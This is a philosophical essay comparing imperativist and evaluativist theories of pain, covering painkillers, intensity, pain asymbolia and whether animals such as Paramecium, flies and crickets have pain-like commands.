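Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that information can't move anyone by itself. The belief that there is beer in the fridge moves someone to go to the kitchen only if she wants a beer. Bain suspects that philosophers have extended this idea from beliefs to experiences, and that this is why almost none of them try to explain unpleasant pain as simply a perception of damage. In Martínez's example, someone who learns that her foot is damaged still has to conclude that this is bad and that she had better do something about it, and she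 may not reach those conclusions.

Imperativists link pain directly to action, because a command specifies what to do. Klein writes on The Brains Blog that if he obeys the command in his aching ankle, the problem will normally resolve itself. Carruthers thinks a representation of badness moves people only indirectly, by influencing their decisions.

Bain agrees with the imperativists that pain motivates directly, but he thinks a description can too, if it describes something as bad. Michael Smith argues that a belief can't also work like a desire, because a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it and a desire doesn't. Bain replies that perceptions needn't disappear in this way, and his example is a stick in water, which still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. He finds it natural that a person is moved to act when the bad state of her body is impressed on her.

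This removes one argument against evaluativism, but it doesn't explain how an experience of badness moves anyone. Bain leaves it to his opponents to show that such an experience can't motivate. Imperativists would have an advantage if they could say what a command adds.

### Orders that people can ignore

People can understand an order and do nothing about it. In *Pain as Reasons*, Martínez imagines a father telling his daughter, Celia, to switch off the light and go to sleep. She may ignore him until he uses a tone that shows he is serious. Martínez considers two explanations of why she then obeys, and thinks neither works for pain. If the tone moves her, the counterpart in pain would be something about how the pain feels, which is what imperativists wanted the command to explain. If her belief in his authority moves her, the explanation won't cover babies and animals, who have no beliefs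 about the authority of their pains. Bain raises a similar difficulty for Klein's claim that people accept their bodies' authority.

Martínez's own explanation relies on a model of how people combine competing motives. In his example, a student called Iris has a terrible toothache, is sleepy, and intends to study all night. Martínez represents each of these states as a ranking of possible outcomes. The ranking for her sleepiness puts going to bed above studying, and the ranking for her intention does the reverse. Iris combines all the rankings into one plan and tries to bring about the highest-ranked outcome she can.

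The distance K between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes that they put in opposite orders. If R₁ to Rₙ are the rankings for Iris's various states and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, each between 0 and 1, her plan is the ranking S that makes this sum as small as possible:

D(S) = w₁K(R₁, S) + w₂K(R₂, S) + … + wₙK(Rₙ, S)

Iris has much control over the weight of her intention to study, but hardly any over the weight of her toothache. Martínez suggests that a pain may allow only a narrow range of weights, such as 0.25 to 0.27. The toothache moves her because her brain is wired to give it a weight in that range, whatever she believes about its authority.

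This explains how a pain can move someone who would rather ignore it. But the explanation depends mostly on the fixed weight and little on the command. Iris's intention also has a ranking, and she can drop it. An evaluativist could say that the toothache represents the tooth as being in a bad state, and that Iris's brain is wired to give this information a fixed weight in her decisions.

Martínez could answer that any state with this role is a command, since on his theory a state commands whatever it has the function of getting done. But then the toothache counts as a command because its function is to get Iris to deal with her tooth. Calling it a command would describe how it works without explaining why she can't ignore it.

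### Pains as reasons

Bain argues, against the imperativism of Klein, Hall and Martínez, that a command doesn't show why acting on it makes sense. He adapts Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to switch on any radio he believes to be off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and doesn't expect to enjoy it. We can predict what he will do, but we can't see any point in it from his perspective. Bain thinks that if we are told the bather's pain commands her to lift her foot, we likewise learn a source of her inclination but not why she should act on it.

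In one of the two defences he considers, an imperativist compares pains to orders shouted so loudly that they hurt the listener's ears, which gives her a reason to obey so that the shouting stops. But this explains the force of the command by how unpleasant it is to receive, when the command was supposed to explain the unpleasantness.

An imperativist might instead say that pain gives us reasons because obeying it is usually good for the body. Bain replies with a case in which an evil genius has rewired a woman's brain so that gentle touches hurt and injuries don't. Her lover's caresses are agonising. Obeying her pains no longer protects her body, yet she has an excellent reason to stop the caresses, and we would understand her doing so even if she knew about the rewiring.

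In *Pain as Reasons*, Martínez replies to this argument by first distinguishing motivating reasons, which explain what someone does, from justifying reasons, which make an action a good idea. A man who believes it is freezing outside when it is actually warm has a motivating reason to put on a heavy coat, but a justifying reason to wear a light jacket.

Martínez then observes that commands can provide both kinds of reason. "Pull over, driver" works through the speaker's authority, while "Get all the *x*-terms on the left-hand side" works because it is good advice about solving an equation. Celia obeys her father's order because he is her father, but the order is also good advice, because she will be tired at school if she stays up. Martínez calls orders like this "benevolent-dictator imperatives" and thinks pains are among them. Pains are coercive because their weight is nearly fixed.

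Pain's commands are usually good advice because of how they got their content. On Martínez's theory, a pain commands a person to get rid of bodily damage because getting rid of damage helped her ancestors survive and reproduce. Obeying her pains will therefore usually be good for her body.

People in pain also try to get rid of the pain itself, so Martínez has four things to explain:

| | Why people do it | Why it is often a good idea |
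|---|---|---|
| Looking after the body | Pains have a nearly fixed weight in their plans | Pains usually give good advice |
| Getting rid of the pain | People tend to avoid messages that nag them | Some pains nag to no purpose |

Martínez's explanation of why people look after their bodies doesn't fully answer Bain. The man with the radios could have a command to switch them on, with a weight he can't change, and Martínez's formula would then predict his behaviour just as it predicts the bather's. If switching on radios were also good for his health, but he didn't know it, he would have a justifying reason to do it but still wouldn't see any point in it. Martínez could doubt that people in pain always see a point in what they do, since a baby pulls away from heat without thinking. But Bain's evaluativism doesn't require thought either, only that the heat's effect on the baby's hand strikes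 the baby as bad.

### Painkillers and the messenger

Taking a painkiller for a toothache removes the pain but leaves the tooth as it was. If the pain is only a message about the tooth, this looks like attacking the messenger. Martínez traces the comparison to Plutarch's story of Tigranes, who beheaded the man who told him that his enemy Lucullus was approaching. The objection applies to reports and commands alike, because either way the painkiller doesn't change what the message is about.

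Philosophers have pressed the shooting-the-messenger objection mainly against evaluativists. Paul Boswell writes in *Making sense of unpleasantness* (2016) that their view seems to make taking a painkiller as unreasonable as shooting the messenger. *Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain 2017) reports Hilla Jacobson's version, which says that bad news is bad because of the event it concerns and the effects of hearing it, not because someone delivered it. If a toothache only conveys that a tooth is in a bad state, having the toothache shouldn't be a further misfortune. Michael Brady makes a similar point about beliefs. A patient who correctly comes to believe that she is seriously ill, and that this is bad for her, is no worse off for believing it, leaving aside the consequences.

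Brian Cutter and Michael Tye reply that unpleasant pain naturally makes people want to be rid of the unpleasantness, and that it is bad to have an experience one wants not to have. This makes pain bad apart from its effects, but not bad by nature, because the same pain wouldn't be bad for someone who lacked the desire. *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* distinguishes these two ways of being bad.

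Bain imagines a character called Coolman, who has an intensely unpleasant pain but doesn't want the unpleasantness to stop. Cutter and Tye's view implies that this pain isn't bad in itself for Coolman, which Bain finds hard to accept. Cutter and Tye answer that Coolman's mind is malfunctioning, since a properly working mind would want the unpleasantness to stop. That explains why he seems odd to us, but it doesn't cover babies. A healthy baby may be unable to form desires about its own experiences, yet pain is surely bad for it.

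*Transparency About Painkillers* raises a different problem by arguing that evaluativists' existing explanations of why people take painkillers conflict with transparency, the view that someone who attends to a pain finds only the state of her body. This seems to be a problem for Cutter and Tye, whose explanation requires the sufferer to have a desire about her experience.

Bain prefers to say that unpleasant pain is bad in itself because the sufferer seems to encounter the bad state of her body and isn't merely told about it. He compares this with grief. A death strikes a grieving person as awful, and we pity her for being in that state as well as for the death. He argues that since the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself and consists in perceiving the badness of a bodily state, perceiving this badness is bad in itself.

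The argument is valid, but an imperativist could make one just like it. She could say that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself, that it consists in a command to repair the body, and that receiving this command is therefore bad in itself. Bain has to rely on our finding it more natural that encountering something bad is bad than that receiving a command is. The example of grief gives him some support, though Kauppinen, an imperativist, thinks grief contains a command too.

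Bain also thinks that a separate desire for the pain to stop, rather than the pain's unpleasantness, motivates someone to take a painkiller. A painkiller would end the pain, but that doesn't show that the pain was directed at its own ending. In an example Bain borrows from Wittgenstein, a punch in the stomach takes away a man's desire for an apple, although he didn't want a punch.

### Pain as spam

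Martínez answers the painkiller objection by comparing insistent pains to spam, since a message can be worth silencing whatever its content. Suppose it is late at night and Iris has a dentist appointment in the morning. Her toothache keeps outcomes in which someone treats the cavity *now* at the top of her plan, which interferes with studying and sleeping, things she could actually do. She can do nothing more about the tooth that night, so it is reasonable to take a painkiller.

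In his later paper on the philosopher Nikola Grahek, Martínez compares this to text messages about a stranger's stolen bicycle. One message is easy to ignore, but a flood of them disrupts even someone who doesn't care about the bicycle. A song stuck in someone's head can also make it hard to concentrate, even if its lyrics are irrelevant to her.

He supports the comparison with research on other kinds of message. Smokers who see health warnings on cigarette packets sometimes cover them up or put their cigarettes in a case. Doctors who get too many computer alerts click them away or switch the system off, which researchers call "alarm fatigue". Martínez's examples of pains that nag to no purpose include:

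- pain from surgery or chemotherapy, which urges patients to avoid treatment that they need
- pain from nerve damage, which may direct someone to look after her hand when the problem is in the nerve
- hyperalgesia, in which pain is more severe than it should be.

He puts the agonising caresses in the same category. The command to deal with damaged skin is bad advice because the skin is fine, but it keeps the person from planning for any other goal. This gives her a good reason to stop the pain, but not to protect her skin.

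Martínez accepts that, on this view, we aren't justified in stopping a pain whose command is good and has the right degree of force. He points out that giving up pain altogether would be unwise, given what happens to people who can't feel it. But a useful pain, like a useful operation, can still be bad to undergo.

Bain asked Martínez to compare two cases in which the same injury heals equally well, one with pain and one without. People would presumably choose to heal without the pain. Martínez replies that if the pain didn't help the injury to heal, it was spam. If it did help, the injury must have healed in some other way in the painless case, and he thinks the cases are then too different to show that pain is bad in itself. But people often make such comparisons. Someone can prefer a gentle alarm clock to a siren even though both would wake her, and we learn something about the siren from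 her preference.

Bain has a better example against the idea that pain is bad because it disrupts people's plans. An old man called Stan is walking barefoot on a beach, minutes before a painless death that he has accepted, and waiting for the sun to disappear. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, and a brief, intense pain distracts him so that he misses the moment. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him for just as long. The stone doesn't injure him, and neither event upsets him. Bain thinks the version with the stone is slightly worse for Stan. The disruption is the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. Martínez would have to say that the two endings are equally good, which is hard to believe.

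The example shows that people have a reason to avoid the hurting itself, which the comparison with spam leaves out. This is compatible with the claim that people often take painkillers because pain disrupts their lives.

Reflexive imperativists can explain the motive for taking a painkiller more simply. If a toothache has the content "Less of me!", taking the painkiller obeys the command instead of silencing it. Klein can say something similar about his second command. But neither command makes clear why having the pain is bad. A neon sign that flashed "Switch me off!" would give nobody a reason to switch it off unless the flashing was annoying or wasted electricity. Klein adds that pain interferes with a person's agency, but the rustle interferes with Stan's agency just as much. Kauppinen appeals to a general concern to avoid unpleasant experiences, so he has the same difficulty about babies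 as Cutter and Tye.

### Intensity and competing demands

Severe pain gives people more reason to act than mild pain does, so an imperativist has to say what makes one command more intense than another. Klein and Martínez define intensity by how commands rank one another. They illustrate this with Autovon, an American telephone network from the Cold War, whose keypad had four extra keys for setting a call's priority. An "immediate" call could cut off a "routine" call but had to give way to a "flash" call, so the instruction for an immediate call ranked some other calls above its own. In the same way, the command in a sore finger gives way to the one in a severe toothache.

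They distinguish intensity from urgency, which depends on what else is happening. An aching toe becomes less urgent when a bear appears, but the command in the ache needn't have changed.

Comparing two commands doesn't settle what to do when there are three. Klein and Martínez mention a hiker whose feet hurt more than she is hungry or thirsty, and say it isn't obvious whether she should stop, given that she is both. Suppose that she can rest where she is, walk to a stream, or walk further to a hut that has food and water. The stream is on the way to the hut. We can use Martínez's formula to combine her three demands, with invented weights:

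| Demand | Weight | Best option | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore feet | 0.45 | Rest | Stream | Hut |
| Thirst | 0.30 | Stream | Hut | Rest |
| Hunger | 0.25 | Hut | Stream | Rest |

The plan "rest, then stream, then hut" matches the ranking for her feet. It reverses two pairs in the ranking for thirst and all three in the ranking for hunger, so its total distance is 0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.35. The plan "stream, then hut, then rest" reverses two pairs for her feet, none for thirst and one for hunger, so its total is 0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.15. This is the lowest total of the six possible plans, so she walks to the stream, even though her feet have the largest weight. If the weight for her feet rose to 0.60 and the others stayed the same, the plan that starts with rest would have the lowest total.

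This result seems sensible, but it doesn't fit Klein and Martínez's definition of intensity. Each demand in the table is what they call "selfish", because it ranks its own satisfaction above the others'. They say that when two commands are selfish, neither is more intense than the other. For her feet to hurt more than she is hungry, the command in her *hunger* would also have to rank resting her feet above eating, and the command in her thirst would have to rank resting them above drinking. All three demands would then rank resting above going to the hut, and her feet and her thirst would both rank it above going to the stream. With the same weights, she would rest. Lesser demands could never combine to outweigh a greater one, because each of them would already rank satisfying the greater one above its own satisfaction.

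Klein and Martínez could weaken their definition, so that a lesser demand gives way only when nothing else is at stake. Otherwise they would have to let the weights represent how severe a pain is. Martínez seems to do this when he describes hyperalgesia as pain with the wrong range of weights. But a weight isn't part of a command's content. If it determined how much a pain hurts, two pains with the same content could hurt to different degrees, as Cutter and Tye said imperativists would have to accept. In the joint paper, the weights instead explain why some people discount pains that are just as intense as other people's.

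Even a consistent ranking might measure a pain's priority rather than how much it hurts. This is less of a problem for Klein, who separates a pain's intensity from the suffering it causes. Martínez thinks the hurting consists in the command, so he needs the ranking to capture how much a pain hurts. Bain's example of the neutral urge to stop at a cliff edge makes this difficult, since that urge outranks almost everything else. Martínez could say that this urge has a different content from pain, but he would need to explain why high priority hurts with one content and not with the other.

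Extreme pain is another test of Klein and Martínez's definition. Someone under torture may already want the pain to stop more than she wants anything else, and still fear that it will get worse. The demand that it stop can't rank any higher among the demands she actually faces. The definition can handle this because it allows comparisons with hypothetical demands. She might be willing to endure the present pain to save a friend's life, but not a worse pain. Bain asks what she would then be unable to stand. He thinks it is how the pain feels, and that a brief change in her priorities wouldn't make anyone cry out.

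## What pain asymbolia shows

In a case report from 1928, a patient with pain asymbolia jerks her palm lightly at a painful stimulus, says it hurts, smiles, and holds out her hand for more. This is awkward for imperativists, because if her pain were a command to protect her hand, it ought to make her do so.

Asymbolia challenges imperativists' explanation of how pain moves people, but it doesn't refute imperativism outright, because a command is still a command when nobody obeys it. Imperativists have to say what has gone wrong in these patients. The patients may receive the command without being moved by it, they may not receive it, or what they feel may not be pain.

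### The patients

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel wrote the 1928 report and named the condition. "Asymbolia" already meant the inability to connect words or other signs with their meanings, as Klein and Duval (2023) explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*

The study with the strictest criteria, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), came sixty years later and described six patients with damage to one side of the brain, the left in four and the right in two. The damage varied in extent but always included the insula, an area of cortex folded deep within the side of the brain.

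*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes how the researchers selected and tested these patients. The patients had to be alert and cooperative, with no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history. They also had to perceive pain normally but react weakly or not at all to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. The researchers used heat, pinpricks, pinches and heavy pressure, overextended the patients' joints, and squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons. They also threatened the patients with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. None of the patients groaned or became angry, and some laughed.

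Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, adds that none of the six patients grimaced or pulled away, although their hearts beat faster and they sweated. When the researchers warned them that something painful was coming, five did nothing, while the sixth reacted to visible threats.

The researchers also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, the patients first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but in a sample of eight people, only a very large difference would have been. The gap between the shock they first called painful and the one they called intolerable was over 600 per cent greater in the patients than in the controls.

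The near-normal threshold is some evidence that the patients feel pain. But they had felt pain normally for years before their brain damage, so they might have recognised a shock as strong as those that used to hurt, without feeling pain.

Stengel's patients also ignored dangers that weren't yet causing pain. One recognised the horn of a lorry coming towards him, but didn't react and was almost run over. Some harmed themselves, for example by putting their fingers in flames.

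### Klein's explanation and Bain's objection

In *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015), Klein argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, so their bodies' commands no longer have authority over them. Griffith and Kind report that he compares asymbolics to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise the policeman is talking to him.

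This explains the man who ignored the lorry, since someone who doesn't care about being injured has no reason to get out of the way. Klein also links asymbolia to depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. Klein and Duval found similar cases in the older medical literature. In 1907, Sollier described a woman who said being pricked was like it happening to someone else. In 1928, Pierre Janet described a patient whose arm "felt like withdrawing" from a pain that "did not reach the soul".

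Janet's patient fits Klein's account better than Berthier's patients do. Someone who receives a command but doesn't identify with it might still feel her arm start to withdraw, whereas Berthier's patients didn't withdraw at all. Bain's main objection to Klein concerns this lack of withdrawal. He agrees that asymbolics don't care about their bodies, but asks why this should stop an unpleasant pain from making someone pull his hand out of scalding water. He also asks why the patients say the pain isn't unpleasant if it is.

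Bain was criticising Klein's 2007 theory, on which a single command makes a pain both motivating and unpleasant. Klein later separated pain from suffering, so he can now explain why people with asymbolia don't find pain unpleasant. Someone untroubled by her body's orders has little reason to command herself not to have the pain. Klein can also explain why pain doesn't motivate them by saying that orders move only people who accept their source. But wincing doesn't look like obedience, so it is unclear why people would stop wincing when they no longer accept their body's authority.

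On Bain's evaluativism, pain is unpleasant only if the damage strikes a person as bad, which it can do only if she cares about her body. He compares this with fear. Someone who watches a rock fall towards a vase will be afraid for the vase only if she cares about it. An asymbolic can likewise feel that his hand is being damaged without the damage striking him as bad. His pain then isn't unpleasant, so he has no urge to pull away.

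Bain claims that imperativists can't adopt this explanation, because they have no reason to expect a command to disappear when someone stops caring about her body. Kauppinen's version of imperativism may be an exception, because it makes the command depend on what the person cares about. If she didn't care about her body, an injury to it might not produce a command.

Thirst is a problem for both Klein and Bain, because Schilder and Stengel's 1928 report mentions that the patient still drank when thirsty. Bain suggests that the patient may have stopped caring about damage to the body but still cared about its needs. A similar reply is harder for Klein, because he thinks pain and thirst are both orders from the body. He would have to claim that the body had lost its authority only about injury, which comes close to repeating that pain no longer moves the patient.

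### Pain without the command

Nikola Grahek introduced philosophers to asymbolia in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. He thought the patients' sensory cortex still registers the location, quality and strength of a pain, but that brain damage cuts this cortex off from the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion, which would normally give the pain its emotional significance. On his account, the patients still feel real pain, but it doesn't distress them or move them to act.

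Martínez agrees with Grahek that in asymbolia the pain itself lacks something. He argues against Klein that a pain should disrupt what people are doing even if they don't care about its content, just as a flood of unwanted messages would. Yet people with asymbolia seem to ignore their pains without effort. Klein could reply that pain disrupts people's plans only because they give its command a high priority, which they wouldn't do if they didn't accept the body's authority.

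Martínez finds Grahek's model too crude, because it has one part of the brain produce a finished sensation and another add emotion to it. His own model runs from report to command, in line with the idea that mental states closer to behaviour are more likely to be commands:

1. The nervous system works out what is happening to the body, such as whether something is heating an arm enough to damage it. The result is the sensory side of pain, which is mostly descriptive.
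2. Limbic structures combine this with other information, such as the person's goals and whether she has something more urgent to deal with.
3. If the threat is serious enough, they issue a command like "Fix that damage!", and dealing with the damage moves up her list of things to do.

In asymbolia, the first step still occurs, but brain damage prevents the command from being issued. The patient still has the sensation that accompanied all her previous pains, so it makes sense that she calls it pain.

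Martínez supports this order with a 2000 paper by the pain researcher Donald Price. In Martínez's summary, Price holds that the sensory side of pain causes the affective side and never the reverse. The affective side combines signals from nociception with information about the context into an overall sense of threat to the person's body and self.

This fits Martínez's steps, but it doesn't show that the last one produces a command. A sense of threat sounds at least as much like an evaluation as a command, so Bain could accept the same steps but say the last one represents the damage as bad. Klein could accept the sequence too, because he thinks suffering is a reaction to pain.

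A fault in how the brain processes pain also doesn't explain why the man ignored the lorry. Martínez could say that the limbic system also turns sights and sounds into commands, and that the damage affects those commands too. But Bain points out that asymbolics also ignore verbal warnings. Normally, someone who believes she is about to be injured will try to avoid the injury, even if she can't yet see or feel anything.

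Martínez allows that an abnormal disregard for the body may be part of the explanation. This fits easily into his model, in which the commands from the limbic structures depend partly on the person's goals. If staying uninjured were no longer one of those goals, the limbic structures might send no command. This would answer Bain's claim that imperativists can't explain why a lack of care would remove the command, but it would also make a broken connection in the brain less necessary to the explanation.

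Klein thinks that a pain consists only of a command, so he can't say that the patients are in pain but the command is missing. Martínez can say this, because he thinks that pain also has descriptive content.

### Whether the patients are in pain

Griffith and Kind argue that the clinical reports don't show that asymbolics feel pain. When Schilder and Stengel pricked one woman's hand and asked whether it had hurt, she said it had, but she didn't know what it was and thought perhaps it was her heart. The question invited the answer "yes", and she put the pain in the wrong place. In 1931, Schilder and Stengel reported on ten more patients, two of whom remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they hadn't felt it. Rubins and Friedman (1948) had two patients who kept saying a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood.

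Many of the patients also had aphasia, an impairment of language. Five of the ten in the 1931 report recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from aphasia, so some may have had trouble understanding the questions or finding words. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several conditions. They compare it to muteness, which can result from brain damage or removal of the larynx.

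Duval and Klein reply that the insula is close to areas important for language, so damage to one often affects the other. Some patients had asymbolia without aphasia and described what they felt as pain. Duval and Klein suggest that those who never reported any pain may have been insensitive to pain and misdiagnosed. That is possible, but if doctors diagnose asymbolia only in people who report pain, the fact that all asymbolics report pain is not evidence about the condition. Excluding the other patients also leaves fewer cases.

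Griffith and Kind's second argument doesn't depend on the reports. Grahek says that pain is essentially complex, with a sensory side and an emotional side, and that asymbolics have only the first. If both sides are essential to pain, then what asymbolics feel can't be pain. Duval and Klein answer that pain may typically have both sides without needing both in every case. Human beings have kidneys, for example, but someone who has lost both kidneys and lives on dialysis is still human. This seems a good reply, though it makes the question partly about how to classify an unusual state.

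Griffith and Kind describe Thomas Park as taking a position in between. On their reading, he accepts that asymbolics feel pain but thinks the pain is still slightly unpleasant. (Martínez instead lists him among those who deny that what asymbolics feel is pain.) The shock experiment gives this position some support, because the patients eventually called the shocks intolerable. But a sensation can be intolerably strong without being a pain, as when someone hears a very loud noise.

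Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolics are in pain, and they think imperativists would benefit from sharing that doubt. If asymbolics aren't in pain, they are not a counterexample to the claim that pain always motivates people. Klein hasn't adopted this response.

### What further tests could decide

Grahek relied on six papers, each about a few patients. But Duval and Klein point out that in neuropsychology, one rigorously studied patient can be enough to show that two abilities are separable. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy whose seizures made them behave as if in pain although they reported none, which is the reverse of asymbolia. But a seizure might produce the behaviour directly, without any command or unpleasant feeling.

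Klein and Duval also draw on more common conditions, such as depersonalisation, which by some estimates as many as 70 per cent of people experience at least once. These cases would provide far more evidence, but only if asymbolia is an extreme form of depersonalisation, which Klein's opponents needn't accept.

The interpretations do lead to different expectations about new patients:

| Interpretation | What is wrong | What one would expect |
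|---|---|---|
| Grahek | Pain has lost its emotional significance | Normal reactions to spoken warnings |
| Klein | The patient doesn't care about his body | Indifference to every kind of bodily threat |
| Bain | The same, so damage doesn't seem bad | The same indifference, and pain that isn't unpleasant |
| Martínez | The brain doesn't issue the command | Pain that doesn't interrupt other tasks |
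| Griffith and Kind | Different things in different patients | Experiences that vary with the accompanying condition |

The reported indifference to warnings already counts against Grahek's account. To test Martínez's objection to Klein, researchers could ask a patient without aphasia to read out numbers while they gave her either painful shocks or harmless vibrations that felt equally strong. If the shocks slowed her reading more than the vibrations did, she would still be receiving an insistent signal, contrary to Martínez's proposal. If they didn't, Klein would have to say that pain interrupts only people who care about their bodies.

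Researchers could also threaten something the patient values other than her body, such as a vase. If she reached out to save the vase but not to protect her hand, this would support the view that she had stopped caring specifically about her body. If she ignored both, her indifference would be too general for Klein's or Bain's explanation.

Because asymbolia sometimes goes away, doctors could ask a patient to describe the same stimulus during the condition and after she recovers. They should ask what it feels like, not whether it hurts. If she said after recovering that the stimulus had felt like someone else's pain during the condition, that would favour Klein. If she said she had felt only pressure, that would favour Griffith and Kind. Her memory might be unreliable, but doctors could compare it with what she had said at the time.

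Martínez leaves open how to think about chronic pain in people with asymbolia. Someone who had chronic back pain before her stroke could say whether it still kept her awake. Her answer would show whether asymbolia removes the disruption caused by long-lasting pain as well as the reaction to a pinprick.

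## Which animals would have painful signals, and whether they would feel them

Crickets, unlike patients with asymbolia, can't tell us what a pinprick feels like. But by Klein and Martínez's test, a cricket's internal signal has imperative content as long as various threats set it off and it leads to one protective response. Even organisms without a brain can pass this test.

### Commands in a single cell

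Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, describe some of the simplest control systems that could protect an organism. In one, several sensors each compare a reading with a set point, such as a preferred temperature. The system adds up the differences, and if the total is high enough, the organism escapes. This would suit an organism with only one possible response, and they give the escape reaction of the single-celled *Paramecium* as an example.

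Suppose that such a cell escapes whenever the total reaches 1. The numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Heat | Acidity | Touch | Total | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot water | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Escape |
| Collision with something solid | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Escape |
| Warm, slightly acidic water | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | Escape |
| Warm water | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Carry on |

The signal is whether the total has reached 1. If it has, we know what the cell will do but not what is threatening it. In the third row, neither the warmth nor the acid would have been enough alone. Because diverse causes always produce the same response, the signal counts as a command, roughly "Get away!" A descriptive theorist could still translate it as "It's dangerous here", and it is hard to say which parts of a single cell are the sender and the receiver. Both problems also arise for organisms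 other than *Paramecium*.

Klein could reply that his commands also specify a body part and a priority, but priority is easy to add. Farnsworth and Elwood describe a system with two responses in which a strong signal for one makes the other harder to trigger. They report that the roundworm *C. elegans* has many connections of this kind, including a circuit that combines attractive and repellent stimuli. A worm's commands could therefore differ in priority just because of how its neurons connect.

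### What a command lacks

Many commands in the human body are never felt. Martínez and Barlassina's example of a clear command is an instruction in the motor system to move the right hand. People feel the hand move, but they don't feel the instruction as pleasant or unpleasant, and they usually aren't aware of it at all. So even if the way pain feels depends on a command, as imperativists say, imperative content isn't enough for feeling, and finding a command in *Paramecium* doesn't show that it feels pain.

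An intentionalist can reply that content explains what a conscious state feels like, while another theory has to explain which states are conscious. This is reasonable, but it means that we can't determine which animals are in pain from any version of imperativism alone.

Klein holds that hunger, thirst and pain must be conscious, and that this lets an animal rank them and plan around them. That explains what consciousness would be good for, but not what makes a command conscious. If ranking were enough, the roundworm's commands would be conscious too. Planning is more demanding, so Klein could say that a command is conscious only if the animal can use it to plan. He would then need a reason to think that no animal could plan without feeling anything.

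Martínez could distinguish a toothache from a motor instruction by saying that the toothache's command goes to the system that makes a person's plans, while the motor instruction goes to her muscles. He would still have to explain why commands to the planning system are felt. Barlassina and Hayward's command, "Less of me!", is part of an experience, so their theory assumes a conscious state and explains only why it is unpleasant.

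Evaluativists also need to explain what makes a state felt. In *On Valence*, Carruthers says that valence need not be conscious. It can attach to an unconscious memory and draw attention to it, and the memory becomes conscious only then. An animal could therefore represent something as bad without feeling bad, just as it could have an internal command that it didn't feel.

### Whether a snail has to represent its own mind

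Reflexive imperativists face another worry about animals. If valence is the command "Less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself, then an animal seems to need to represent its own mental states for its experiences to have valence. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether any animals except humans can represent mental states. But Carruthers notes that researchers attribute valence to nearly every animal that can learn what is good or bad for it, including snails and many insects.

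Carruthers raises this worry against a view he rejects, but he doesn't think it refutes the view. The command refers to the experience with an indexical, a word like "me" or "this" whose reference depends on where it occurs. A label that reads "Peel me off" refers to itself without containing the concept of a label. A snail's state could likewise refer to itself even if the snail had no concept of an experience. Carruthers adds that other philosophers already posit something similar. Nicholas Shea, for example, argues that the error signals in learning represent other representations without using concepts.

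This shows only that a snail could have such a command. When a snail crawls off a hot surface, it ends both the threat to its body and its unpleasant state, so we can't tell which of them the command was about. To find out, we would need an animal that could relieve the unpleasant state without removing the threat, as a person might by taking an aspirin. Farnsworth and Elwood cite an experiment in which octopuses that couldn't avoid a noxious stimulus preferred places they associated with a local anaesthetic. Reflexive imperativists would expect this, though Martínez could say that the octopuses were stopping a useless message. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a review of work on crustaceans, insects, spiders and their relatives, found no evidence that any of them prefer painkillers or local anaesthetics.

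### Hungry flies, burned crickets and squeezed larvae

Since imperative content doesn't settle whether an animal is in pain, researchers look for behaviour that a reflex couldn't explain. They often test whether an animal weighs avoiding harm against its other needs, tends its wounds, and learns from the harm.

The first test assumes that a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment that found both a reflex and a trade-off in the same animals. Appel and Elwood gave hermit crabs gradually stronger electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage whatever shell they had, but they abandoned a less preferred type of shell at a lower voltage than a preferred one.

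Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, ran a similar test on fruit flies. The flies had five minutes to reach food by crossing an area that gave them 75-volt shocks. About 70 per cent of the flies that had gone 24 hours without food crossed it, but only a small fraction of the fed flies did. Each group had 28 or 29 flies. When there was no food to smell, the hungry flies avoided the shocks too, so hunger hadn't simply made them numb.

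The researchers also found part of the mechanism, a group of about four neurons on each side of the brain that the flies needed to avoid the shocks normally. When the researchers silenced these neurons, even fed flies were more willing to cross. In hungry flies that could smell food, other neurons suppressed the group's response to the shock. This looks more like the brain turning a command off, as Klein thinks happens in painless injury, than like one command outranking another. It also closely resembles the connections in the roundworm. A trade-off rules out a fixed reflex, but it may require only a few well-placed connections.

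For the second test, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports how crickets responded to heat on one antenna. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* gives the details. Each of 40 male and 40 female crickets had three treatments in random order: five seconds' contact with a soldering iron at 65°C, the same contact with an unheated iron, and handling without the iron. Observers who didn't know which treatment a cricket had received then watched ten minutes of film. After the hot iron, crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna as after the unheated one, and they groomed it for about four times as long as after handling alone.

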